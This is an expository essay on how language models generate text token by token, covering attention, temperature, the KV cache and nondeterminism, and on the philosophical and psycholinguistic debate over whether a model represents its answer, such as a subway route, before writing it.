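# Auto-regressive generation and whether a language model represents its answer before writing it

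## How a language model writes an answer one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. To write a reply, a program picks a probable next piece, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the reply is complete. This is called auto-regressive generation. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin call models that write this way the most common language models in use today.

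Because a language model writes its answer one token at a time, we can ask whether it represents any of the answer before writing it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) uses the example question "How can I get from Jackson Heights to NYU?" and supplies an answer that begins "You can take the F from Roosevelt Avenue" and gives a route to West 4th Street station, near the university. Someone who knows New York will normally think of a route and then state it. A language model has to produce "You" before "can" and "can" before "take", and some philosophers conclude that it never represents a route at any point. Their conclusion rests partly on claims about how the networks operate, which researchers can check by mathematics, by reading the numbers inside a network, by changing those numbers and by comparing models with human speakers.

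### From text to hidden states

A network computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur side by side, until it has a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Frequent English words become single tokens, usually with the space in front attached, and rarer words are split into parts. Text in other languages tends to be split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin show a German title of 12 words that becomes 27 tokens. The subway question is about ten tokens long. In a chatbot, the software puts a block of instructions (the system prompt) in front of the question and adds markers for whose turn it is, and the model continues that whole text.

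Each token has a number that identifies one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's input vector. In Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each vector inside the network is a list of 16,384 numbers. The network also uses information about each token's position to account for the order of the tokens.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 126 in the Llama model. At every layer, each position has its own vector, called a hidden state. One run of the text through all the layers is called a forward pass. Nearly all current language models use a type of network called a transformer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook's chapter on transformers, describe a layer as two operations, each of which adds its result to the vector already there. The feedforward step transforms the vector at each position separately,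 and attention is the only operation that moves information between positions.

Attention works as follows. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it multiplies the query of i with the key of every position j from the start of the text up to i, which yields one number per position for how well the two match. It scales these numbers and turns them into weights a_ij that add up to one. The result is the weighted sum of the values:

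output_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j, for all j ≤ i

A layer does this many times in parallel, with different queries, keys and values, so one "head" might track grammatical agreement while another links a pronoun to its noun. Because j ≤ i, no position can use text that comes after it.

Attention also lets a network represent an ambiguous word differently in different contexts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that "bat" receives the same vector whether it refers to the animal or to the piece of sports equipment, but this is true only of the input vector, since the token has one row in the table. The hidden states above it differ because attention can mix in information from other words in the sentence, such as "cave" and "flew" in "Out of the cave flew a bat", or "batter" and "dropped" in "The batter dropped his bat".

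The rule against looking ahead, though, means that the state at a token can't reflect the words after it. The example sentence in the philosophers' paper is "A bat is stuck in the window." If nothing precedes that sentence, the state at "bat" is the same for both meanings, whatever comes later. Only the states at later tokens can distinguish them. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" means the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired" and the road if it continues "was too wide". The state at "it" is computed without either ending, so it can at best carry some information about both meanings.

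### From scores to the next token

Only the top hidden state at the last position is needed to choose the next token. The network multiplies that state by another matrix, often the embedding matrix turned on its side, and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. Take the text "You can take the", and pretend that the vocabulary holds only four tokens, "F", "E", "R" and "7", all of them trains that stop in Jackson Heights. Let the scores be 3, 2, 1 and 0 (invented, to keep the arithmetic easy). A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities:

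p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which the model's operator sets. At T = 1 the four exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 31.2, so "F" gets a probability of 20.1/31.2, or 0.64.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| E | 2 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| R | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
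| 7 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Temperature changes how much a higher score raises a token's probability, but never the order of the candidates. A token that is one point ahead of its rival is about 2.7 times as probable at T = 1, and about 4.2 times as probable at T = 0.7. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and at very high T the candidates become almost equally probable. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the leading word has a probability of 0.44 at T = 1, 0.95 at T = 0.1 and 0.25 at T = 100.

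A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Always taking the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding or "temperature 0", is simpler but tends to give bland and repetitive text. Drawing from the full distribution produces odd tokens often enough to spoil sentences, because each one is improbable but there are so many of them. Operators therefore lower the temperature or remove the least likely tokens before the draw. According to a rule of thumb from Stephen Wolfram that Hattiangadi and Schoubye repeat, a temperature of 0.7 or 0.8 works best.

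If the program draws "F", it appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "You can take the F". These depend on the draw. In the textbook's example, "the" has a probability of 0.33 as the next word after "So long and thanks for". Once the program has drawn "all" and appended it, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A single draw can also shift the probabilities of tokens a dozen places later. After "F", a well-informed model should later give "West" a high probability as the station to get off at. If the program had instead drawn "R", a train that stops at 8th Street but not at West 4th Street, "West" would be a mistake in the same place.

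The cycle repeats until the model draws a special token that marks the end of the reply, or until the text reaches a set length.

Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning in words, before the final answer. The same loop produces both, one token at a time. Users often see only part of this text. The software developer Ronacher (2025) notes that some providers hide the reasoning tokens or show other informational text in their place. Anyone asking whether an answer exists before the model writes it therefore has to specify before which token. A model that reasons its way to the F train has written the route in its chain of thought well before the reply opens with "You".

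### What passes from one step to the next

A language model carries nothing from one token to the next, apart from the text, that could change its next step. People often go further and describe it as starting from nothing at every token, discarding all its work after each prediction and processing the text again as if for the first time. This is a misleading account of the computation.

Because no position can attend to later tokens, appending "F" to the text doesn't change the hidden states at "Jackson", "NYU" or any other earlier token, so the software doesn't compute them again. It stores the keys and values that each layer made from those states in the KV cache, and when a new token arrives, it runs only that token through the layers. At each layer, the new position compares its query with all the stored keys and combines the stored values according to how well their keys match. The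 blog post *KV Cache Invalidation* points out that changing a token early in a conversation makes the cache useless from that point on, because all the later states depended on that token.

Suppose the middle layers compute something about the F line or West 4th Street while processing the question mark after "NYU". Whether they do is a question for experiments. The keys and values at that position stay available for the rest of the reply, so when the text reaches "get off at", attention can retrieve that information directly and the model doesn't have to recompute it from the words. Each step therefore passes on both the token that the program drew and a growing store of intermediate results that later steps can read.

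Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so the last layer's output never enters the cache. Anything the network works out only in that layer reaches later positions only through the token sampled from its output. The probabilities aren't cached either, so once "F" is in the text, no later step can look up that "E" had a probability of 0.24.

Given the network's weights, the tokens up to position i determine every hidden state at position i. One could therefore delete the cache in the middle of a reply, rebuild it from the text and continue as before. If a thousand copies of the model receive the subway question and have all written "You can take the", they have the same hidden states, the same scores and the same probability of 0.64 for "F". Randomness enters only when the next token is drawn, so a model cannot keep the result of a random choice that it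 has not written down.

Language models can give varying answers even at temperature 0, where no token is drawn at random, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which the machine adds them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to the way providers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes with the load on the server and affects the order of the additions. This can slightly change the scores, which can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The forward pass gives exactly the same result when the batch is exactly the same.

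The company tested the explanation by rewriting the software so that batch size no longer affected the output. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that with ordinary software, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. With the rewritten software, all 1,000 replies were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect whether the final answer is correct. But these differences are noise in the arithmetic and don't give the model a hidden place to store a decision.

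Engineers can also make the draw itself repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets the user fix a seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. With the seed fixed, the same request gives the same reply even at temperatures above 0.

### Knowledge, representation and commitment

The question of whether a language model "has an answer" before it writes can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

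A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are the same in every conversation. Training consists largely of predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text, and a network that gets better at predicting what follows "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has to learn, in some form, who wrote what. Jurafsky and Martin describe a model that is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The most probable next token is "Charles", and after the program appends it, the most probable next token is "Darwin". If a model answers such questions reliably for thousands of books, its weights must hold something that links books to authors.

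That does not yet tell us whether a hidden state represents the answer before the model writes it. When the model wrote "Charles", some state may already have carried information about "Darwin" too. Or the network may have held only enough information to favour "Charles", and computed "Darwin" a step later with "Charles" in its input. The output is the same in both cases. The state from which the model computes a 0.64 probability for "F" trivially carries information about "F". The question worth testing is whether any state, or part of one, represents content further ahead, such as West 4th Street when the text has only reached "You can take the". Such a state, or part of one, is called an answer representation.

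Committing to an answer is stronger than representing it, because the choice must stay fixed over later tokens or later turns of a conversation. A hidden state could represent several routes without settling on any, or it could settle only part of an answer. In the worked example, "F" and "E" together have a probability of 0.88, and both trains stop at West 4th Street, so a model could be nearly certain of the station before the train has been chosen. A consistent answer is poor evidence of earlier commitment. Once "F" is in the text, every later state depends on it, and a competent model will describe a trip on the F whether or not anything favoured that trip before the draw.

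### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two main ways to look for an answer representation. The first is to train a probe, a small predictor that takes a hidden state as its input. To look for the station, they would collect many questions about subway trips, record the hidden state at each question mark, and train the probe to predict the station where the model's reply will tell the traveller to get off. If the probe then does well on new questions, the station is decodable from the state. However, the state at the question mark surely carries traces of "Jackson Heights" and "NYU", and a powerful enough probe could learn the subway map and work out the station itself. That is one reason to keep probes small and to compare them with predictors given only the words of the question. A related tool, the logit lens, needs no training. It converts a state from a middle layer into token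 probabilities as if it came from the final layer. Jurafsky and Martin warn that this does not always work well, because training doesn't prepare the middle layers for that use.

Even a perfect probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. In the university lecture *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) therefore separates the representational evidence that probes give from causal evidence. Researchers get causal evidence through an intervention, in which they alter a hidden state during the forward pass and observe how the output changes. In an example from the course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025*, a model reads "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" and gives "35" a probability of 0.40 as the next token. Setting one component's output to zero lowers that probability to 0.15, so the component affected the prediction. The drop alone does not show what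 the component contributed, because many kinds of damage would make a sensible continuation less likely.

A more telling intervention replaces the original content with something specific. Researchers might change the part of the state from which the probe reads "West 4th Street" so that the probe reads "Times Square" instead, then let the model continue writing. If the reply now sends the traveller to Times Square, the model causally used the information. If it still ends at West 4th Street, the information was decodable, but this reply did not depend on it at that place in the network, perhaps because other positions held copies or because the model worked out the station only when it was about to write the name.

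## The argument that no answer lies behind the words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that there is no route inside the network for such an experiment to change. This is part of their broader argument that nothing a language model writes has any meaning. Most of the philosophical debate is also about meaning, and only parts of it bear on whether an answer exists before the model writes it.

### From intentions to meaning

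Hattiangadi and Schoubye reason roughly as follows:

1. Sounds and letters have no meaning in themselves. The same string could mean something else in another language, and there are infinitely many possible languages.
2. When someone uses an expression, her intentions help to determine which of its possible meanings it has.
3. Such an intention can be implicit. A speaker has it if she has a thought and that thought explains why she says what she says.
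4. Nothing inside a language model is a thought that explains its output in this way.
5. A language model's output therefore has no meaning. It seems meaningful because readers treat it as if a competent speaker had produced it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with examples. Sita, an imaginary English speaker, sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and her listeners take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, which makes sense only if "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to. But a speaker's intentions don't settle everything, so Sita can't tell a group of Canadians in Toronto that something is "in the boot" and mean the trunk of a car, because she has no reason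 to expect them to understand her that way.

The intentions can be implicit, which answers the objection that people, and children especially, don't think about linguistic conventions when they talk. Sita has a concept for each expression she understands, and two for "bat". These concepts correspond systematically to the expressions and to what they stand for. She speaks as she does because of a thought composed of these concepts, whether or not she can report any of this.

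Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the subway question to argue that a language model has no such thoughts. In their example, someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU. She interprets the question using one concept for the neighbourhood in Queens and another for the university, then represents the possible answers as the set of ways to get from one to the other. She searches her memory and recalls that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, which is near NYU. These beliefs, together with a desire to answer sincerely, lead her to recommend the F.

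On their account, a language model instead calculates how closely the question's tokens are related to those in its vocabulary and draws the next token, which might be only the letter "Y". The information it retrieves from memory is about sequences of tokens, such as how likely "Ja", "ck" and "son" are to occur together with some other token. It never interprets the question and has no beliefs about Jackson Heights, so no belief about a route can explain its reply.

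The claim about Sita is also a hypothesis. Hattiangadi and Schoubye introduce it with "presumably", and psychologists have measured how much of an answer people plan before they speak.

### Meaning without an answer, and an answer without meaning

A photocopy of written directions to NYU is meaningful, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept, but the photocopier doesn't represent a route. Text can therefore have meaning even if nothing in the device that produced it represents the answer. Conversely, a network could have a state that represents "West 4th Street" from the end of the question onwards and causes the reply to end with that name. Its output could still fail some further condition for meaning, perhaps because the network has never had any contact with the station. One can therefore accept Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion about meaning and still think that language models represent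 answers in advance.

The claim that no answer is there rests on several more specific claims about language models, which differ in how one could check them.

| Supporting claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Tokens don't carry meaning, and an ambiguous word has the same vector in both senses | By analysis for the input; by experiment for the hidden states |
| Training produces at most beliefs about the statistics of tokens | The training method is known; what a network learns from it is an empirical question |
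| The model has no memories of Jackson Heights or NYU | By experiment |
| The tokens it samples among have no proposition in common | By analysis, with a subway map |
| Path-dependence lets it give inconsistent answers | That it can do so follows from the design; how often it does is an empirical question |

Researchers have tested the claim about memories by looking for knowledge of places in hidden states. The other claims need analysis before anyone tests them, because several prove less than they seem to.

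### Tokens and word senses

A program can join the tokens of a text and recover every character, although Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the tokenizer discards information a reader needs for interpretation. The tokens don't show which of them, alone or in groups, are units of meaning, but human listeners don't get that information either. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out that the same stream of sound can be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it", so the listener has to infer where the words begin and end. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make tokens look more meaningless than they usually are by splitting "How", normally a single token, into three letters.

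Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about "bat" holds only for the input vector. In one of their examples, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They hold that there is no fact of the matter about what "bat" means here. But when the model processes "bat", attention has access to "mammals" and "fly" from the question, so the state at that position can carry the animal sense. Stone and Stojnić say there is strong evidence that language models encode fine-grained word senses, and they use "racket" to explain how this could happen. Training pushes the vectors for some occurrences of the word in one direction because that helps to predict nearby words like "tennis" and "serve", and pushes others in another direction because that helps to predict "din" and "banging".

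A sceptic can accept all this. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, denies that language models have communicative intentions, opinions or beliefs, but describes attention as a way to tell whether "bank" means a financial institution or the side of a river.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also maintain that the encoding loses information about what a piece of text is for. Kwon (2026) provides some direct evidence against this in *They Infer What You Meant*. A probe trained on the hidden states of six models from four families could tell whether a person sharing something with the model wanted recognition or an evaluation. Three of the six models still tended to respond to the surface of the message, for instance by criticising the code of someone who had shared a finished project. Information about a speaker's purpose can therefore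 survive the encoding, but the model may not act on it.

### Choosing between trains

Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that the many ways Sita could phrase her answer all express the same proposition. The tokens a language model draws from don't share a proposition, because some mean nothing by themselves and others lead to different claims. Since each draw affects the later ones, the model can give different and even contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions, and no change of context explains the difference.

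Their example illustrates this poorly. The F and the E both go to West 4th Street, and in the daytime the R goes to 8th Street, which is labeled "8 St-NYU" on the subway map. With the invented scores from the worked example and a temperature of 1, a model that has written "You can take the" has a 0.97 probability of continuing with "F", "E" or "R", and each of these begins a correct answer. Even "7" can lead to a correct answer if the reply goes on to mention a change of trains.

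"You can take the F" and "You can take the E" express different propositions, but they don't contradict each other. Someone who knew all three routes might recommend the F on Monday and the E on Tuesday for no particular reason. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe Sita as representing a set of possible routes before she speaks, so she too must choose a proposition as well as a wording.

A reply that sends the traveller to West 4th Street on the R, which does not stop there, would be better evidence that the model had not represented a route. Random draws can produce such a reply, but people also misspeak and misremember. The argument therefore depends on how often the replies conflict, and whether they conflict in ways that would be strange if the model had represented a route. Researchers have measured this by asking a model the same question many times.

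Sita also speaks word by word. Once she has said "You can take the F", the rest of her sentence has to fit the F. So the fact that later words in a reply depend on earlier ones can't by itself show that no route was represented before the reply began.

### What training can and cannot show

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that developers train language models to predict tokens from start to finish, so any implicit beliefs a model has are about correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the next one. They add that the same kind of network can process proteins, brain scans or images, and that nothing in a transformer distinguishes these from language.

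The description of training is incomplete, because developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict text. Stone and Stojnić describe this as optimising a "reward model", which scores whole outputs by how suitable they are as the next contribution to a dialogue. A reply that gets the traveller to NYU can earn a higher score than one that doesn't, even if both are equally typical of text on the internet.

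The larger problem is that the argument infers what a system's internal states are about from what developers train it to do. Natural selection favoured human brains that helped people to leave descendants, but nobody infers that Sita's beliefs about the subway are really beliefs about descendants. A network can more easily predict which station follows "take the F and get off at" if it has stored where the F goes. It might instead have stored only many word patterns, but one can't tell from the training objective. The fact that an untrained transformer could equally well have learned about proteins is irrelevant, because the question concerns the weights of a network that has learned from text.

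Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make a related argument in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* by comparing a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is good at naming who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started optimising it for play, with new colours and moulds. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its manufacturer never redesigned it for that. The paper likens language models to Play-Doh because developers further train them to answer questions and give advice.

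Grzankowski and colleagues also draw a comparison with biology. Some biologists once hoped to explain evolution entirely by the copying of genes, but found that they also needed to describe how genes work together in a genome and how whole organisms live and die. In the same way, they argue, next-token prediction explains how a model assembles a paragraph but not what it has learned about how the parts of a paragraph fit together. This is a good reason not to stop at "it only predicts the next token", but it doesn't establish that the structure of a particular answer is present before the first word. A model could apply its knowledge of how answers fit together a little at a time.

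### Other sceptics

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they define form as anything observable in language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Their best-known illustration is an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. It still could not pick out a coconut, because it has learned only how the word "coconut" goes with other words.

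The octopus example shows that this has little to do with when an answer is chosen. If the octopus had overheard enough conversations about the subway, it could settle on "the F to West 4th Street" before starting to reply and still be unable to find the platform.

Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) focuses more on how people talk about these systems. In one example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She gets the same answer from BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model. Bob has a communicative intent that BOT lacks. He knows that Alice is listening, and he has some idea of what she wants to know and how his answer will affect what she believes.

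Shanahan separates the bare model, which only predicts text, from the system built on it. To turn the model into BOT, a developer has to add both software that manages the conversation and a system prompt that introduces BOT as a knowledgeable AI agent and gives sample questions with answers. Shanahan thinks it makes no sense to attribute beliefs to the bare model. He thinks it does make sense for the whole system, but that a system as simple as BOT has no beliefs because it can't check its words against the world or argue about them with others.

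This distinction matters more now that many assistants can search the web. An assistant might fetch directions to NYU and add them to the text before it begins its reply. The system would then contain the route in plain words before replying, regardless of what the bare model had represented when it read the question.

Shanahan argues that, for the bare model, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" doesn't amount to knowing where Burundi is. He compares it to knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", which isn't knowledge of a fact about twinkling. He is right that predicting a word differs from knowing a fact. But a network could predict "little" from a memorised string and "Burundi" from stored information that also helps it name the country north of Burundi. Shanahan allows that a language model encodes knowledge in the way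 an encyclopedia does. Representing an answer before writing it would require more than stored knowledge, but it wouldn't require BOT to have beliefs in his sense.

### The replies about meaning

Researchers are divided. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The published replies to the sceptics argue in very different ways that a model's words have meaning, and only some of these arguments are relevant to what happens inside the model.

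Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely states that he proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would be about nobody. Luke's sentence is about Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The name has the same history in the text a language model learns from, so perhaps the model's word "Peano" also refers to Peano.

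Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but argue that borrowing a name requires an intention. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who wrote that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. They add that a general intention to speak as one's community does would not decide between the two meanings of "bat". Mandelkern and Linzen had already allowed that a speaker may need a lightweight, implicit intention to use a word as the community does, and they leave open whether language models can have one. The dispute therefore still depends on what is inside the model, though externalism was supposed to make it unnecessary to look there.

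Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, try to do without such intentions. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates a woman called Lucie as a high credit risk. They compare the program's information about her to a mental file. A file is about the dominant causal source of its information, even if all of that information is wrong. If most of the information that matters in the file came from Lucie, the output is about her.

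Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a program can't have a file without encoding the information in it, and that language models encode no information about people or things. This second claim is empirical, and they defend it with the points about tokens and training. They also argue that a language model has a single vector for the name "Muhammad", so either nobody is the vector's dominant source or everyone the model mentions by that name is the famous boxer. This repeats the mistake about "bat", because the hidden states at "Muhammad" can differ between texts about boxing and loans. They are right that a causal link to Lucie is not enough, since everything has causes and most effects don't represent what caused them.

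Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the reply that most closely addresses whether a model has an answer before it writes. They hold that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be a chip inside the envelope, as long as people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model that has learned how "stamp", "letter" and "payment" are related has learned part of what "stamp" means. They argue that a model's design and training data can't show whether it has learned these relations, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

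On this basis Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two kinds of intention. An utterance has semantic intent if it arises from an internal representation of its meaning, and they think language models meet this condition. Pragmatic intent involves planning what to achieve with a sentence. They consider it "probable" that large models do some implicit planning, though less than people do. If either claim is right, a model's words reflect an internal representation of meaning or some planning. But the claim about planning, made in 2022, was a conjecture based mainly on what models could do and on early studies of their internal states.

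Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond with an example from logic. Even if a model uses "and" exactly as the rules of logic require, an electronic circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, without thereby expressing the concept "and". Structure alone doesn't determine what the parts stand for. This is a serious objection to the view that meaning consists only of relations between concepts, although Piantadosi and Hill hold a weaker view, on which reference can be one aspect of a concept's role. But the objection doesn't show that the structure is absent. If a network has a state that differs between replies that end at West 4th Street and replies that end at 8th Street, and that state determines which station the model will name, then the network contains the route in the sense that matters here, regardless of what makes the state refer to a place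 in Manhattan.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend a more modest view. A photocopy of a biography, even one made by accident, refers to Shakespeare because of its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. They argue that a language model's output can inherit meaning in a similar way, even when it contains sentences nobody has written before. A program that picks words at random might by luck produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but this would be no more a sentence than a pattern in the dunes. A language model differs because its output depends on whether its training text is intelligible, so a model trained on gibberish will produce gibberish.

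Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a language model responds only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the grammar of English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on the same strings in English\* would end up with the same weights and give the same output, so the meanings make no difference. A photocopier also fails this test, since it makes the same marks whether the original is in English or English\*, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful. Speakers of English\* would also find the model's output perfectly intelligible, so the example doesn't remove the property the model is supposed to respond to.

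Lederman and Mahowald describe a case that is hard to explain on their own modest view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, and it can't have inherited that reference from the training text. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so for them this is evidence that GPT-4 has intentions.

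The finished text is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had chosen Robespierre when it first wrote "Marion". The text would look the same if the model had written the name without representing anyone in particular, then given a first clue that fitted several revolutionaries, and then added clues consistent with the earlier ones.

In a response to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Stone and Stojnić reject the idea that words need intentions to have their ordinary meaning, even when people use them. A trivia contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false and loses the point. She didn't intend to use the word "rats", yet it kept its usual meaning. They argue that an utterance counts as a use of a particular word because of the largely automatic process that selected it and the history that connects it to earlier uses. Language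 models also select words by a process with such a history, so on their view the models' words have their ordinary meaning, much as a chess program's output counts as moves in chess.

This seems to mean that a reply can have its ordinary meaning whether or not anything in the model represents a route. Stone and Stojnić agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that there are strong reasons to deny language models communicative intentions. They distance themselves from Cappelen and Dever's more recent "Whole Hog Thesis", which holds that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They object that the thesis doesn't explain what communicative intentions would be if ChatGPT had them.

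### What would count as representing the answer

According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick holds that thought experiments can't settle these disputes and that researchers should study the representations themselves. To do that, they need to know what counts as a representation. Philosophers commonly require that a representation carry information about something, that the system use it because it carries that information, and that it be capable of being wrong.

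Hattiangadi and Schoubye include much of this in their account of Sita. Her concepts must correlate systematically with what they are about, and her thought must explain what she says. That standard isn't restricted to brains. For the subway question, it requires a hidden state that varies with the route in the coming reply and that the model uses to produce that reply.

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its hidden states. Similarly, the wear on a station's stairs carries information about how many people climb them, but the wear plays no part in how the station runs.

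Unlike a mere trace of its cause, a representation can be wrong. Lucie's file, for example, can be about her and still get her income wrong. Similarly, a model might tell the traveller to take the R to West 4th Street because one of its internal states links the R to that station. The answer would be false but would still come from a representation, just as it would if Sita misremembered the map. False replies alone therefore don't show that a model represents nothing. If the same state led the model to make the same mistake in differently worded replies, that would be good evidence that it had stored a false belief about the R, or at least something that works like one.

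Many philosophers think an intention involves still more. Stone and Stojnić summarise theories on which someone who forms an intention commits herself to it and then considers only options compatible with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intentions don't require this commitment, since a thought only has to explain the utterance. So a representation of the F route could raise the probability of "F" without committing the model to that route. If the program drew "E", the reply might go on to describe a trip on the E.

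## How people answer questions

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Sita thinks of a route before she recommends it. Psychology's standard model of speaking follows the same order. Willem Levelt set it out in *Speaking* (1989), and *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) developed the part about finding words. A speaker first prepares a message, the content she wants to express. She then selects words for the concepts in it, at first only as entries in memory with a meaning and a grammar ("train" is a noun and has a plural). Next she retrieves each word's sounds, divides them into syllables, prepares the movements of her mouth and speaks. People produce two or three words a second in fluent conversation and can start to name a clear picture within 600 milliseconds of seeing it. Rival models differ in the details, but Cutler (2002) notes that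 in all of them a message becomes sound in several stages.

The stages overlap, so a speaker can pronounce one word while she is still choosing a later one. *How Incremental Is Language Production?* (Ferreira and Swets, 2002) describes a speaker who wants to express that 17 is the sum of 10 and 7. If she thinks of ten first, she may say "ten" before she knows how the sentence will end, and then have to find a fitting ending, such as "and seven make seventeen". Sita could likewise say "You can take the F" before she has thought of a station. The model requires some message before each word, but it doesn't specify how much of an answer exists before the first word.

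### When people start planning

The gap between one speaker's turn and the next averages about 200 ms, but planning even the simplest sentence takes about 1,500 ms, so people must often plan their replies while the other person is still talking. *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question* (Bögels, Magyari and Levinson, 2015) investigates when this planning starts, using recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of Dutch speakers during a quiz. Each question had two versions. The listener can find the answer midway through "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" but has to wait for the last word of "Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?"

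On average, people replied 640 ms after the early version ended and 950 ms after the late one, so they had done some of the work while listening. The recordings show roughly when they did it, because the electrical signal became more positive about half a second after the decisive word began. In the early version, that was about 2.4 seconds before the question ended. The change was smaller in a separate group who heard the same questions but only had to memorise them. The researchers traced it mainly to areas involved in attention in this group, and mostly to areas that earlier studies had linked to producing words in the quiz group.

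Bögels and colleagues conclude that people start to plan what they will say almost as soon as they can retrieve the answer. More than 90% of the memory group said they had automatically tried to find the answers too, although nobody had asked them to, so people may look for an answer without preparing to say it. The signal is also an average over many questions, and it shows when the activity happened but not which answer someone had found, such as James Bond.

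Other experiments suggest that planning starts later. *The use of content and timing to predict turn transitions* describes studies in which people tapped their fingers or tracked a moving target while taking turns to speak. While listening, they did worse at this extra task mainly in the last half second of the other person's turn. *Working Together* argues that early planning would be a surprising choice, because listening and planning both take mental effort. Bögels and colleagues answer that the tracking study didn't control when planning could begin, and that in the tapping study people's turns didn't depend on what their partner had said. Both sides may be partly right. A later quiz study, *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences*, found that people delay preparing the movements of speech even when they can plan the answer early.

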